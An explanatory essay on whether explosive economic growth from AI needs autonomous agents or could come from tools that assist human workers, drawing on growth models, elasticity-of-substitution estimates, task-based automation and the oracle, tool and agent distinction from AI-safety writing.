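# Does explosive economic growth from AI require autonomous agents, or could tools for human workers produce it?

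## The question and its terms

Economists study growth with models in which workers, machines and knowledge combine to make output. Many of these models predict that adding AI that can do people's work would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today, which is usually called explosive growth. The models specify that the AI replaces human labour, but not what kind of AI could do so. AI tools answer questions and help people with their work, while AI agents carry out the work themselves, choosing each step until they reach an objective. The question is whether explosive growth requires agents, or whether human workers with good enough AI tools could produce it.

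The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes an AI that learns which chemical structures in a large set turned out to be useful drugs, then sorts new structures into promising and unpromising ones. Doctors run the trials and decide what to give to patients. An autonomous agent would instead run the whole drug programme: it would pick the compound, order the synthesis, design the trials, read the results, and move on to another compound if they were disappointing. The tool can make one step almost instant, but the years of laboratory and clinical work that follow still take up the time of a limited number of chemists and doctors. The agent would save much of their time too, though it would still take months to see whether a drug works in patients.

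### Explosive and superexponential growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive in any year when gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces, exceeds 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with the earlier peak excludes quick recoveries from a crash. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same threshold of 30 percent a year.

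Present growth is nowhere near it. The International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2 percent for 2026, as Global Times' *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reported in December. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, on Davidson's figures. Small differences in the rate compound into very large differences in the result:

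| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 percent | 12 years | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 190 |

If AI doubled the world economy's growth rate to 6 percent a year, the economy would be more than three times its present size after 20 years, but growth would still be far from explosive. Evidence that AI tools make workers much more productive is therefore not enough to show that tools could produce explosive growth, which would require a tenfold increase in the growth rate, to 30 percent a year.

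How long the growth must last is less clear. In a 2023 debate published as *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu required growth at ten times the rate of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy pointed out that ten years of 20 percent growth per person would equal about 90 years of progress at the usual 2 percent. A few East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates, but they were catching up with richer countries. The required duration matters because a burst of automation could raise output very fast for a few years and then run out. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a burst as one of three routes to explosive growth, and it qualifies under their year-by-year definition.

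Estimates of the chance of explosive growth vary widely. Besiroglu put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent, both assuming AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Davidson found a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100, but they were given no information about advanced AI. None of these figures is an estimate for tools that assist human workers. Even Besiroglu's 65 percent is no evidence that such tools would be enough, because it assumes AI that can already replace labour.

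Superexponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy that grew by exactly 30 percent every year would be growing explosively, but only exponentially. According to the long-run estimates that Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Growth was therefore superexponential over that period, though it was never explosive.

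The equation dY/dt = aY^c, where Y is output and a and c are constants, can describe both exponential growth and growth at a rising rate. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^(c−1). If c equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve of roughly this kind to 12,000 years of data, and it reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson lists the infinity among the objections to such models. The early data are also uncertain, and growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating around 1900. A more cautious reading is that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

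### How inputs make output

A production function is an equation that gives an economy's output from its inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard one in part of their analysis:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

L is labour, the work that people do. K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. A is productivity, or how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. It rises as technology improves. The exponent α sets the weight of labour. Erdil and Besiroglu take α to be 0.7, so 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.3 percent.

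If capital doubles while labour and productivity stay fixed, output rises by only 23 percent, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Ten times the capital gives about twice the output, and a hundred times the capital gives about four times. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson explains it with the example of a workforce that receives more and more machines. Eventually all the workers are busy running the machines they already have, so another machine adds very little.

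Diminishing returns also stop capital from growing indefinitely by itself. Each year the economy invests a fraction s of its output in new capital, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out, so capital changes by sY − δK. If capital grows tenfold, so does wear, but output only doubles, and investment doubles with it. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. In models of this type, long-run growth has to come from labour or productivity.

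Labour grows about as fast as the population. Productivity grows through new ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine. Besiroglu's example is the chain rule in calculus. But people have had to find the ideas, so the supply of human labour limits this source of growth too.

An input is accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing more output. Capital is accumulable, and human labour used to be, because richer societies had more children. Davidson dates the end of that link to about 1880. AI that could replace workers would make labour accumulable again, since investment buys computers. In the equation above, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, however large the economy already is, so the diminishing returns disappear. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case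 AI for human labour.

In this scheme, a tool makes each hour of human work produce more or raises overall productivity, but it adds no workers.

### Oracles, tools and agents

The distinction between tools and agents comes from the debate about AI safety, where the worry was that a very capable AI might act against human interests. One proposal was to build what *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, calls an oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. According to a reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, he counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability and allows for two kinds of general oracle, one with no agency and one that is a rational agent but can act only through its answers.

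Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the term "tool" for software without any agency. His example, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Because programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, Karnofsky expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool.

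He also insisted that a tool differs from an oracle as others then described it. He took their oracle to be an agent that was either confined or carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas his tool has no motives. Bostrom doubted that the distinction would hold. A reading group participant in *Superintelligence 16* took his argument to be that a powerful enough search for solutions is more or less a goal, so advanced tools would share the dangers of agents.

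That dispute matters a great deal for safety but much less for growth, which depends on who does the next piece of work. Google Maps finds the route, but a person still has to drive. An agent confined to answering questions leaves people as much to do as a calculator with no motives that gives the same answers. For an economic question, it therefore makes sense to define the terms by how work is divided between people and AI. A tool produces information or partial work for a person, who decides and acts. An oracle is a tool that only answers questions. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person approving each one.

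Autonomy is the degree to which a system completes work without taking up human time. It is separate from the ability to plan, since a washing machine has a good deal of autonomy but cannot plan.

Both tools and agents were in use in late 2026. Chatbots that answer questions or draft a letter for someone to correct are tools, while coding agents write, run and repair software over many steps. The same model often underlies both, and they differ in the surrounding software and in how much the user lets the system do without being asked, much as Karnofsky's two programs would suggest. Use at work was still limited. An OECD survey found that fewer than 10 percent of individuals used AI for work every day and that most firms with AI had not reorganised their processes around it, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). Although these figures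 do not separate tools from agents, they make world growth of about 3 percent in 2026 weak evidence about what either could do in wide use.

### The argument for needing agents

The case that explosive growth needs agents has four steps:

1. Growth cannot explode while a slowly growing input limits output.
2. With tools, human labour remains such an input.
3. Removing that limit requires AI that works without people, and such AI must be agentic.
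4. So whoever wants the growth has reason to build agents.

The argument can fail at several points, with different implications. If a slowly growing input does not prevent explosive growth, or if tools can stop labour from being such an input, then people with tools might be enough. If explosive growth requires replacing people, but machines without agency can replace them, then it requires automation but not agents. Even if explosive growth does require agents, the people able to build them may have good reasons not to.

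A slow input limits output, just as the slowest worker sets the pace of an assembly line. Clancy applies this idea to invention, drawing on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose progress requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines do half of them instantly, the other half takes as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers for the remaining tasks doubles the number of people on each, so progress becomes twice as fast, a large gain but far less than a tenfold one. The main objection is that the limit may be far above present output, so growth could be explosive for years before output reaches it. Besiroglu thinks automation could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be done by AI.

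Human labour remains a limit with tools because, by definition, a person still decides and acts, so each further piece of work takes some of that person's time. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process saves at most the time that step took. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast. However, tools might keep reducing the human time that each unit of output requires, so that the same working hours support more and more output.

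The third step contains two claims, that growth requires AI that works without people and that such AI must be agentic. The second needs its own argument, because much work already runs without people and without any choice of actions, as on an automatic production line, and a large enough collection of narrow systems might replace labour with no agent among them. The drug programme shows why someone might still think the AI must be agentic. When a trial fails, somebody has to choose what to try next, and if no person does, the AI must.

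Branwen argues that firms have an incentive to build agents because customers want results and accept advice only when they cannot get results. A driver, for example, would rather be at the destination than know the best route. Karnofsky had already answered a version of this argument, in which teams build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He said that anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That remedy leaves the incentive in place. A stronger objection is that faster growth benefits the whole world, while a firm weighs only its own profits against accidents, lawsuits and regulation, and may do better by selling tools. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure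 to adopt them will always remain.

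## When AI complements human labour and when it replaces it

The argument that explosive growth requires agents holds only if AI tools cannot make up for a shortage of human labour. The common description of tools as complementing workers and agents as replacing them does not establish this, because "complement" has two meanings in economics. In the looser sense, a machine complements labour if it makes an hour of work more valuable, as a nail gun does for a carpenter. In the stricter sense, a machine is a gross complement to labour if extra machines can make up for missing workers only up to a limit. A haulage firm with ten drivers soon reaches that limit, since an eleventh lorry would stand idle.

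A machine can make labour more valuable without being a gross complement to it, in which case a shortage of workers does not cap output.

### The elasticity of substitution

Two inputs, such as capital and labour, are gross complements if their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) defines σ as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their marginal products. An input's marginal product is the output that one more unit of it adds. In competitive markets firms pay each input its marginal product, so σ also measures how much firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is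 0.5.

The constant-elasticity production function has the same σ whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = (0.4 × M^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

M stands for machines, including computers that run AI, and L stands for labour. If both inputs and output equal 1 today, 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of income that go to machines and to labour. When σ is 1, the function becomes Y = M^0.4 × L^0.6, which is the type of equation Erdil and Besiroglu use.

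Suppose machine input rises 100-fold while labour stays the same. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, so M^r falls from 1 to 0.01. The sum in brackets is 0.004 + 0.6 = 0.604, and output is 1/0.604, or about 1.66 times today's. With infinitely many machines the first term would vanish, and output would be 1/0.6, or 1.67 times today's. Higher values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Output with 100 times the machines (today = 1) | Value of one more hour of labour (today = 1) | Output if nobody worked | Ceiling on output, however many machines |
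|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 21 | 4.6 | 16 | none |

At σ = 2, the machines make an hour of work 4.6 times as valuable, a larger gain than at σ = 0.5, but they could also produce 16 times today's output with nobody working. They are both complements to labour in the looser sense and gross substitutes for it. Evidence that AI raises workers' productivity or pay therefore cannot show that σ is below 1, or that labour will limit growth.

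The same is true of AI that multiplies the hours people work, one of several ways *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI. More AI of this kind always makes labour more valuable. But AI twice as good would produce the same output with half the hours, so better AI can make up for missing workers as long as some remain. In the models the paper compares, AI lowers wages only if it is a perfect substitute for labour, which would require a σ far above existing estimates.

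If σ is 0.5 and stays there, machines alone cannot sustain explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, output would reach its ceiling of 1.67 times its starting level within two years.

### Replacing labour one task at a time

A single σ for the whole economy can't show that machines replace people in some activities and help them in others. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead treat the economy as a set of tasks. Labour and capital are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, σ is below 1 because one task is a poor replacement for another. For example, farmers once tilled the soil by hand and now use satellite-guided tractors, but no amount of tilling makes up for a lack of seed.

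Automation in this model means switching a task from labour to capital. To see how this affects workers, suppose we vary the earlier example so that σ between tasks is 0.5 and machines do 40 percent of tasks today, which gives the same income shares as before. Machine input again rises 100-fold. In any task that machines can do, one unit of machinery does as much as one unit of labour.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (today = 1) | Value of one more hour of labour (today = 1) | Ceiling on output, however many machines |
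|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.66 | 2.7 | 1.67 |
| 70 percent | 6.2 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 90 percent | 27 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 percent | 41 | 1 | none |

If machines can do only their original tasks, extra machinery adds little to output. If they can do 90 percent of tasks, the whole workforce moves to the remaining 10 percent, and each of those tasks gets six times as much labour. Output rises 27-fold, and an hour of work becomes 20 times as valuable because people now do only the tasks that the economy is short of. Once machines can do those tasks too, output rises further, but the value of an hour of work falls back to today's level because it is worth only as much as the machinery that could replace it.

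In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to radiologists and Uber drivers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55 percent, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*. Jones argues that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating even 75 percent of their tasks can raise their pay. A self-driving car does an Uber driver's whole job, so drivers' pay would fall. The Mayo Clinic's hiring is only weak evidence for the theory, since one hospital group may have hired more radiologists for reasons unrelated to AI. The theory also does not guarantee that employment will rise. If each radiologist can handle twice as many patients and the number of patients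 stays the same, hospitals need fewer radiologists.

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to answer the old question of whether better computers improve capital or labour. A computer that is twice as good could count as two of the old ones, which would improve capital, or as extra time for its user, which would improve labour. They conclude that it improves capital in the tasks that computers do, and leaves people no better at the tasks they do unaided. A faster spreadsheet adds up the accounts sooner, but it doesn't make the accountant a better judge of whether a client is honest. The accountant's pay may rise anyway, because every set of accounts still needs that judgement.

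National statistics, however, can make automation look like an improvement in labour. When machines take over more tasks, workers concentrate on fewer, and output rises as if each hour of labour had become more productive. The existing capital is spread over more tasks, so capital appears to get worse. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023, the productivity of labour measured in this way grew by 2.3 percent a year, while that of capital fell by 1 percent a year. These statistics therefore cannot show whether AI is making people better at their tasks or taking tasks away from them.

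The distinction between helping workers and replacing them is therefore different from the one between tools and agents. A chatbot that drafts letters replaces the labour of drafting and makes the labour of checking them and deciding what to send more valuable. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices (a standard step in many calculations) extremely fast, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Tools can take over a large share of tasks in this way, but by definition they leave deciding and acting to people, so that share stays below 100 percent.

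### Weak links

When σ is below 1, every task is essential, as in Clancy's account of invention. The scarcest tasks limit total output, and economists call them weak links. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

Jones's best-known illustration is a United States with infinite software. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, and he calculates that an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. People would have all the programs they could use but the same houses, meals and medical care as before. The calculation in Jones and Tonetti rests on a short formula. If a group of tasks earns a share s of all income, and machines become infinitely good at those tasks while everything else stays the same, output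 is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, this gives the ceiling of 1.67 in the first example. For software, s is 0.02, and the gain is about 1 percent at σ = 0.3, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and about 6 percent at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer and assume earns a third of all income. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

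These figures are not forecasts of what AI could do. The software example covers only tasks that software already performs, whereas the main hope for AI is that it will take over tasks people perform now. It also leaves out inventions that unlimited software would help researchers make, which could improve the production of houses, meals and medical care. But it does show that AI could be extremely good at some tasks without making the whole economy vastly more productive. Even the cognitive work example, which assumes far more than present AI can do, adds less to output at σ = 0.3 than a single year of explosive growth.

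The weak links need not all be human. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists land, natural resources and the pace of political and organisational change among the things that could limit growth. Neither agents nor tools would remove a shortage of land.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

Most of the evidence concerns σ between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies, and the average was 0.9. Researchers are more likely to report results that are large and statistically significant, and correcting for this publication bias reduced the average to 0.5. The average fell to 0.3, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.6, when they gave more weight to studies with better methods, such as those that compare industries rather than whole countries. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods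 is partly subjective.

The differences between these averages are large in economic terms. In the first example, σ = 0.9 would put the ceiling at about 99 times today's output, enough for 17 years of growth at 30 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling would be only 1.25 times today's output. So the argument works only if σ is well below 1.

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) estimates σ at around 0.5 from data on 61 American industries between 1987 and 2021. It also describes an earlier review of 2,419 US estimates, which put the plausible range at 0.45 to 0.87.

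Young acknowledges that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Between 1987 and 2021, capital per unit of labour in the American private sector grew by about 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose by about 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If nothing else had changed, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But the same figures fit a σ of 0.5 if new technology was leading firms to use more capital for each worker at any given wage. Data on prices and quantities alone cannot separate the two explanations. Young separates them by assuming that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased materials are unrelated to one another, an assumption he calls heroic. His main results are similar when he relaxes it, but that check takes the estimates of σ as given.

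Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 between tasks. They infer it partly from the estimates for capital and labour, which they treat as an upper bound, and partly from the history of computers. Computing power has become far more plentiful and far cheaper since the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute it for other inputs, they should have used so much more of it that its share of income rose. Computers' share of American private-sector income did rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3 percent.

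That fall is expected when σ is below 1, but a rise would not have proved that σ is above 1. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) show in *Data-Driven Automation* that capital's share can grow even when tasks are gross complements, if machines spread to new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the effect of better machines, which reduce the share.

A more serious difficulty is that AI may not resemble the capital in these studies. Most estimates cover buildings and machinery of every kind, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) warns that they do not measure substitution between AI and labour. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) uses data from European countries and finds that information technology and intellectual property, such as software, are together gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. Since AI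 is much more like software than like buildings, this result counts against assuming a low σ between AI and labour, although it does not show that σ between tasks is high.

### Why substitution may be easier in the long run

A firm that gets cheaper machines today can do little with them until it changes how it works. Over decades, it can redesign its products, rebuild its premises and automate whole stages of production. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Estimates that mostly capture the early response may therefore understate how easily capital and labour can eventually substitute for each other.

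The task model explains why. Jones and Tonetti point out that σ between capital and labour equals σ between tasks only while each task stays with the input that already does it. In the second example, σ between tasks was always 0.5, but output rose 27-fold when machines could be moved into 90 percent of tasks. Someone looking only at total machines, labour and output would conclude that σ was above 2. If machines could do every task, and their productivity relative to people's were the same in each, capital and labour would be perfect substitutes overall, even with σ between tasks at 0.3.

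Past growth gives this reply some support. Young finds that much of the change in how firms combine capital and labour comes from tasks moving between the two, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that most American productivity growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over more tasks. The weak links of 1950 were not permanent, but how quickly today's will disappear is disputed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects automation considerably earlier than he does.

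Estimates of σ from historical data cannot resolve that dispute, because the data cover fairly gradual changes in the mix of capital and labour, and a 100-fold increase in AI would be far outside that range. *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticises a forecast of very large gains from AI that can do remote work. The forecast relies on a σ far above 1 between remote and other tasks, and the comment objects that a high σ in today's economy would not rule out a later bottleneck. By the same reasoning, a low σ today does not show that the bottleneck will last.

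Reorganising production raises the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) only if machines can take over tasks that people used to do. Tools would always leave deciding and acting to people, but firms could still make each human decision cover more output, for example by having a manager approve a month's production plan instead of each order.

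## How growth becomes explosive when AI replaces labour

If AI can replace workers, an economy can expand its workforce, including its researchers, by investing in computers. How fast the economy grows then depends on how much of production and research AI takes over, and how quickly.

### AI workers that investment can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30 percent a year even if technology stood still. They use the production function Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α), with α at 0.7, but L now includes AI systems that each do the work of one person. The economy invests a fraction s of its output. Some of this buys AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys other capital. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the American economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

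c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

For growth to become explosive in an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, about as much as Western countries have, AI workers would need to cost no more than about $15,000 each. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker might cost almost the same amount. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, assume that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and use hardware prices from the time of writing.

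Because the two figures are so close, the result is sensitive to the assumptions. The growth rate in this model is proportional to s/c^0.7, so AI workers at $150,000 each would bring growth of only about 6 percent a year. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) cites estimates of the brain's computing power that are 10 to 1,000 times higher than the one Erdil and Besiroglu use. Their $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, not a robot body for physical work or a salary for a person who checks what the AI does. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, although these have fallen for decades.

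The mechanism does not depend on these particular numbers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the main models and found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research. In the simplest case, machines are a perfect substitute for labour and each machine can build a certain number of new machines a year. If that number stays the same, the economy grows at a constant rate. If technology keeps raising it, each generation of machines multiplies faster than the last, and growth becomes superexponential.

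Land and other natural resources weaken this effect. Suppose they earn 5 percent of income, slightly more than today, and keep that share. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot expand by investing. Those inputs, mostly labour, earn about two thirds of income today, but their share would fall to 5 percent once machines could do all the work. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the population is constant, growth would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. Reaching 30 percent would require technology to improve by 1.5 percent a year. If machines were a poor substitute for natural resources, the resources' share of income would rise as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually slow.

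### AI researchers and the supply of ideas

AI that did research would change how fast technology improves. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

Ȧ = λ × R^β × A^φ

Ȧ is the yearly improvement in technology A, R is research effort, and λ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. If φ is below 1, technology grows by a smaller percentage each year unless research effort keeps rising. This fits the history of rich countries, where the number of researchers has risen greatly while the growth rate has stayed roughly constant.

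The ratio β/(1−φ) determines how much technology gains from extra research. Trammell and Korinek report that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about a third for the American economy. At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually put technology only 26 percent ahead of where it would otherwise be.

This is too little for automated research to produce explosive growth by itself. Suppose machines do all the research, but making goods still takes people. If technology improves by 9 percent, output rises by about 9 percent, and so does the number of machines available for research. The extra machines improve technology by a further 3 percent, the next round adds 1 percent, and the total never exceeds 13.5 percent. According to Trammell and Korinek's formula, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises technology's long-run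 growth only from a third of a percent a year to half a percent.

The temporary effect could be much larger. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, so five more years at the same pace would multiply it by 64. If all of it went into research, total human and AI effort would be about 65 times today's, which at a ratio of a third would eventually raise technology to about four times the level it would otherwise have reached.

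The ratio might also be higher for AI than for people. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, while any number of AI researchers could be copies of the best one. One estimate of the ratio that corrects for this decline is three fifths. The ratio already seems to exceed 1 in some fields. Trammell and Korinek derive a value of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software.

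But some research depends on experiments that must be done in sequence, or on data that only a growing economy generates, and more AI researchers would not remove either limit. Firms might also invest less in new ideas if rivals could overtake each invention within months. Trammell and Korinek are therefore uncertain how automating research alone would affect growth. Its most important effect may be to speed up the invention of machines that automate production.

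### Explosive growth with people still essential

If AI automates part of production and part of research, the two kinds of automation can reinforce each other. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose model Clancy drew on, worked out when this makes growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek present this result for the case where the elasticity of substitution σ is 1.

Suppose the number of people in production and in research is fixed. Leaving out constants, output is Y = A^a × K^α and technology improves by Ȧ = K^β × A^φ. Here α is the weight of machines in production, not the weight of labour as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, and β is the weight of machines in research. The exponent a measures how strongly better technology raises output. The condition for an explosion follows in three steps:

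1. Investment keeps the number of machines roughly in proportion to output, so K is proportional to A^a × K^α. Solving for K makes it proportional to A^(a/(1−α)).
2. The growth rate of technology is Ȧ/A, or K^β × A^(φ−1).
3. Replacing K with the result of step 1 makes this growth rate proportional to A raised to the power aβ/(1−α) − (1−φ).

If that power is positive, better technology makes technology grow faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens when

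[a/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)] > 1

The first bracket is the percentage by which output and the stock of machines eventually rise when technology improves by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research has 1 percent more machines.

When σ is 1 and all tasks matter equally, α and β are the shares of tasks that machines do. The table sets a at 1 and 1−φ at 3, the value that Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues.

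| Machines' share of production tasks | Machines' share of research tasks | Product of the two brackets | Does growth explode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | 0.17 | No |
| One third | 100 percent | 0.5 | No |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 1 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 1.33 | Yes |
| 95 percent | 20 percent | 1.33 | Yes |

If σ is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production and in research, growth explodes only once that share passes 75 percent. People are still essential at that point, since output would be zero without them.

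Erdil and Besiroglu use a special case of this condition in which research needs only inputs that output can buy, and growth explodes if the weight of those inputs in production is above 0.68. They favour this kind of model partly because it fits the past. It predicts that growth accelerates while richer societies have more children, and stops accelerating once that link breaks. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn that this prediction applies the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

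Growth does not become fast as soon as automation passes the threshold. If machines did 76 percent of both kinds of task, technology would have to become at least 64 times better before the growth rate doubled, not counting any burst of investment that automation itself set off.

The result also depends on setting a to 1, which means better technology makes both machines and people more productive. If technology were purely labour-augmenting, a would equal 1−α, and the first bracket would be 1 no matter how many production tasks machines took over. With 1−φ at 3, the product could then be at most a third, so partial automation could never make growth explosive.

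### What changes when σ is below 1

Most evidence suggests that σ between capital and labour is below 1. If so, the weight of machines falls as they become more plentiful, because the tasks left to humans increasingly limit output. In the earlier task example, where σ is 0.5, suppose machines can do 75 percent of tasks. With ten times today's machinery, 1 percent more of it raises output by 0.57 percent. The gain falls to 0.12 percent with 100 times as much machinery, and to 0.01 percent with 1,000 times as much. Output cannot exceed 9.6 times today's level, however many machines there are.

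Research has a similar ceiling. Once production and research are both near their ceilings, further growth depends on human labour again. So if σ is below 1, growth cannot stay explosive while people still do any fixed share of essential tasks.

Growth can still be explosive for a time while machines are taking over tasks, depending on how quickly they do so and how many tasks they eventually take over. In the same example, raising the share of tasks that machines can do from 40 to 90 percent, with 100 times the machinery, multiplied output by 27. The economy would grow by about 32 percent a year if that took 12 years, but by less than 9 percent a year if it took 40.

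### How fast machines take over tasks

Jones and Tonetti estimate this speed from American history. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several industries and in private business as a whole, then judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

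Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, and machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42 percent.

The 87 percent estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if σ between tasks is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5. The last figure would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. ChatGPT's measurement of the pace of automation matters even more. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's contribution to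 past growth at around half. The 87 percent comes from a March version that they describe as preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds itself up, because machines help produce ideas and those ideas allow machines to take over more tasks. In the slow simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. But if 3 percent of tasks always required people, growth would eventually drop to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve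 at their tasks.

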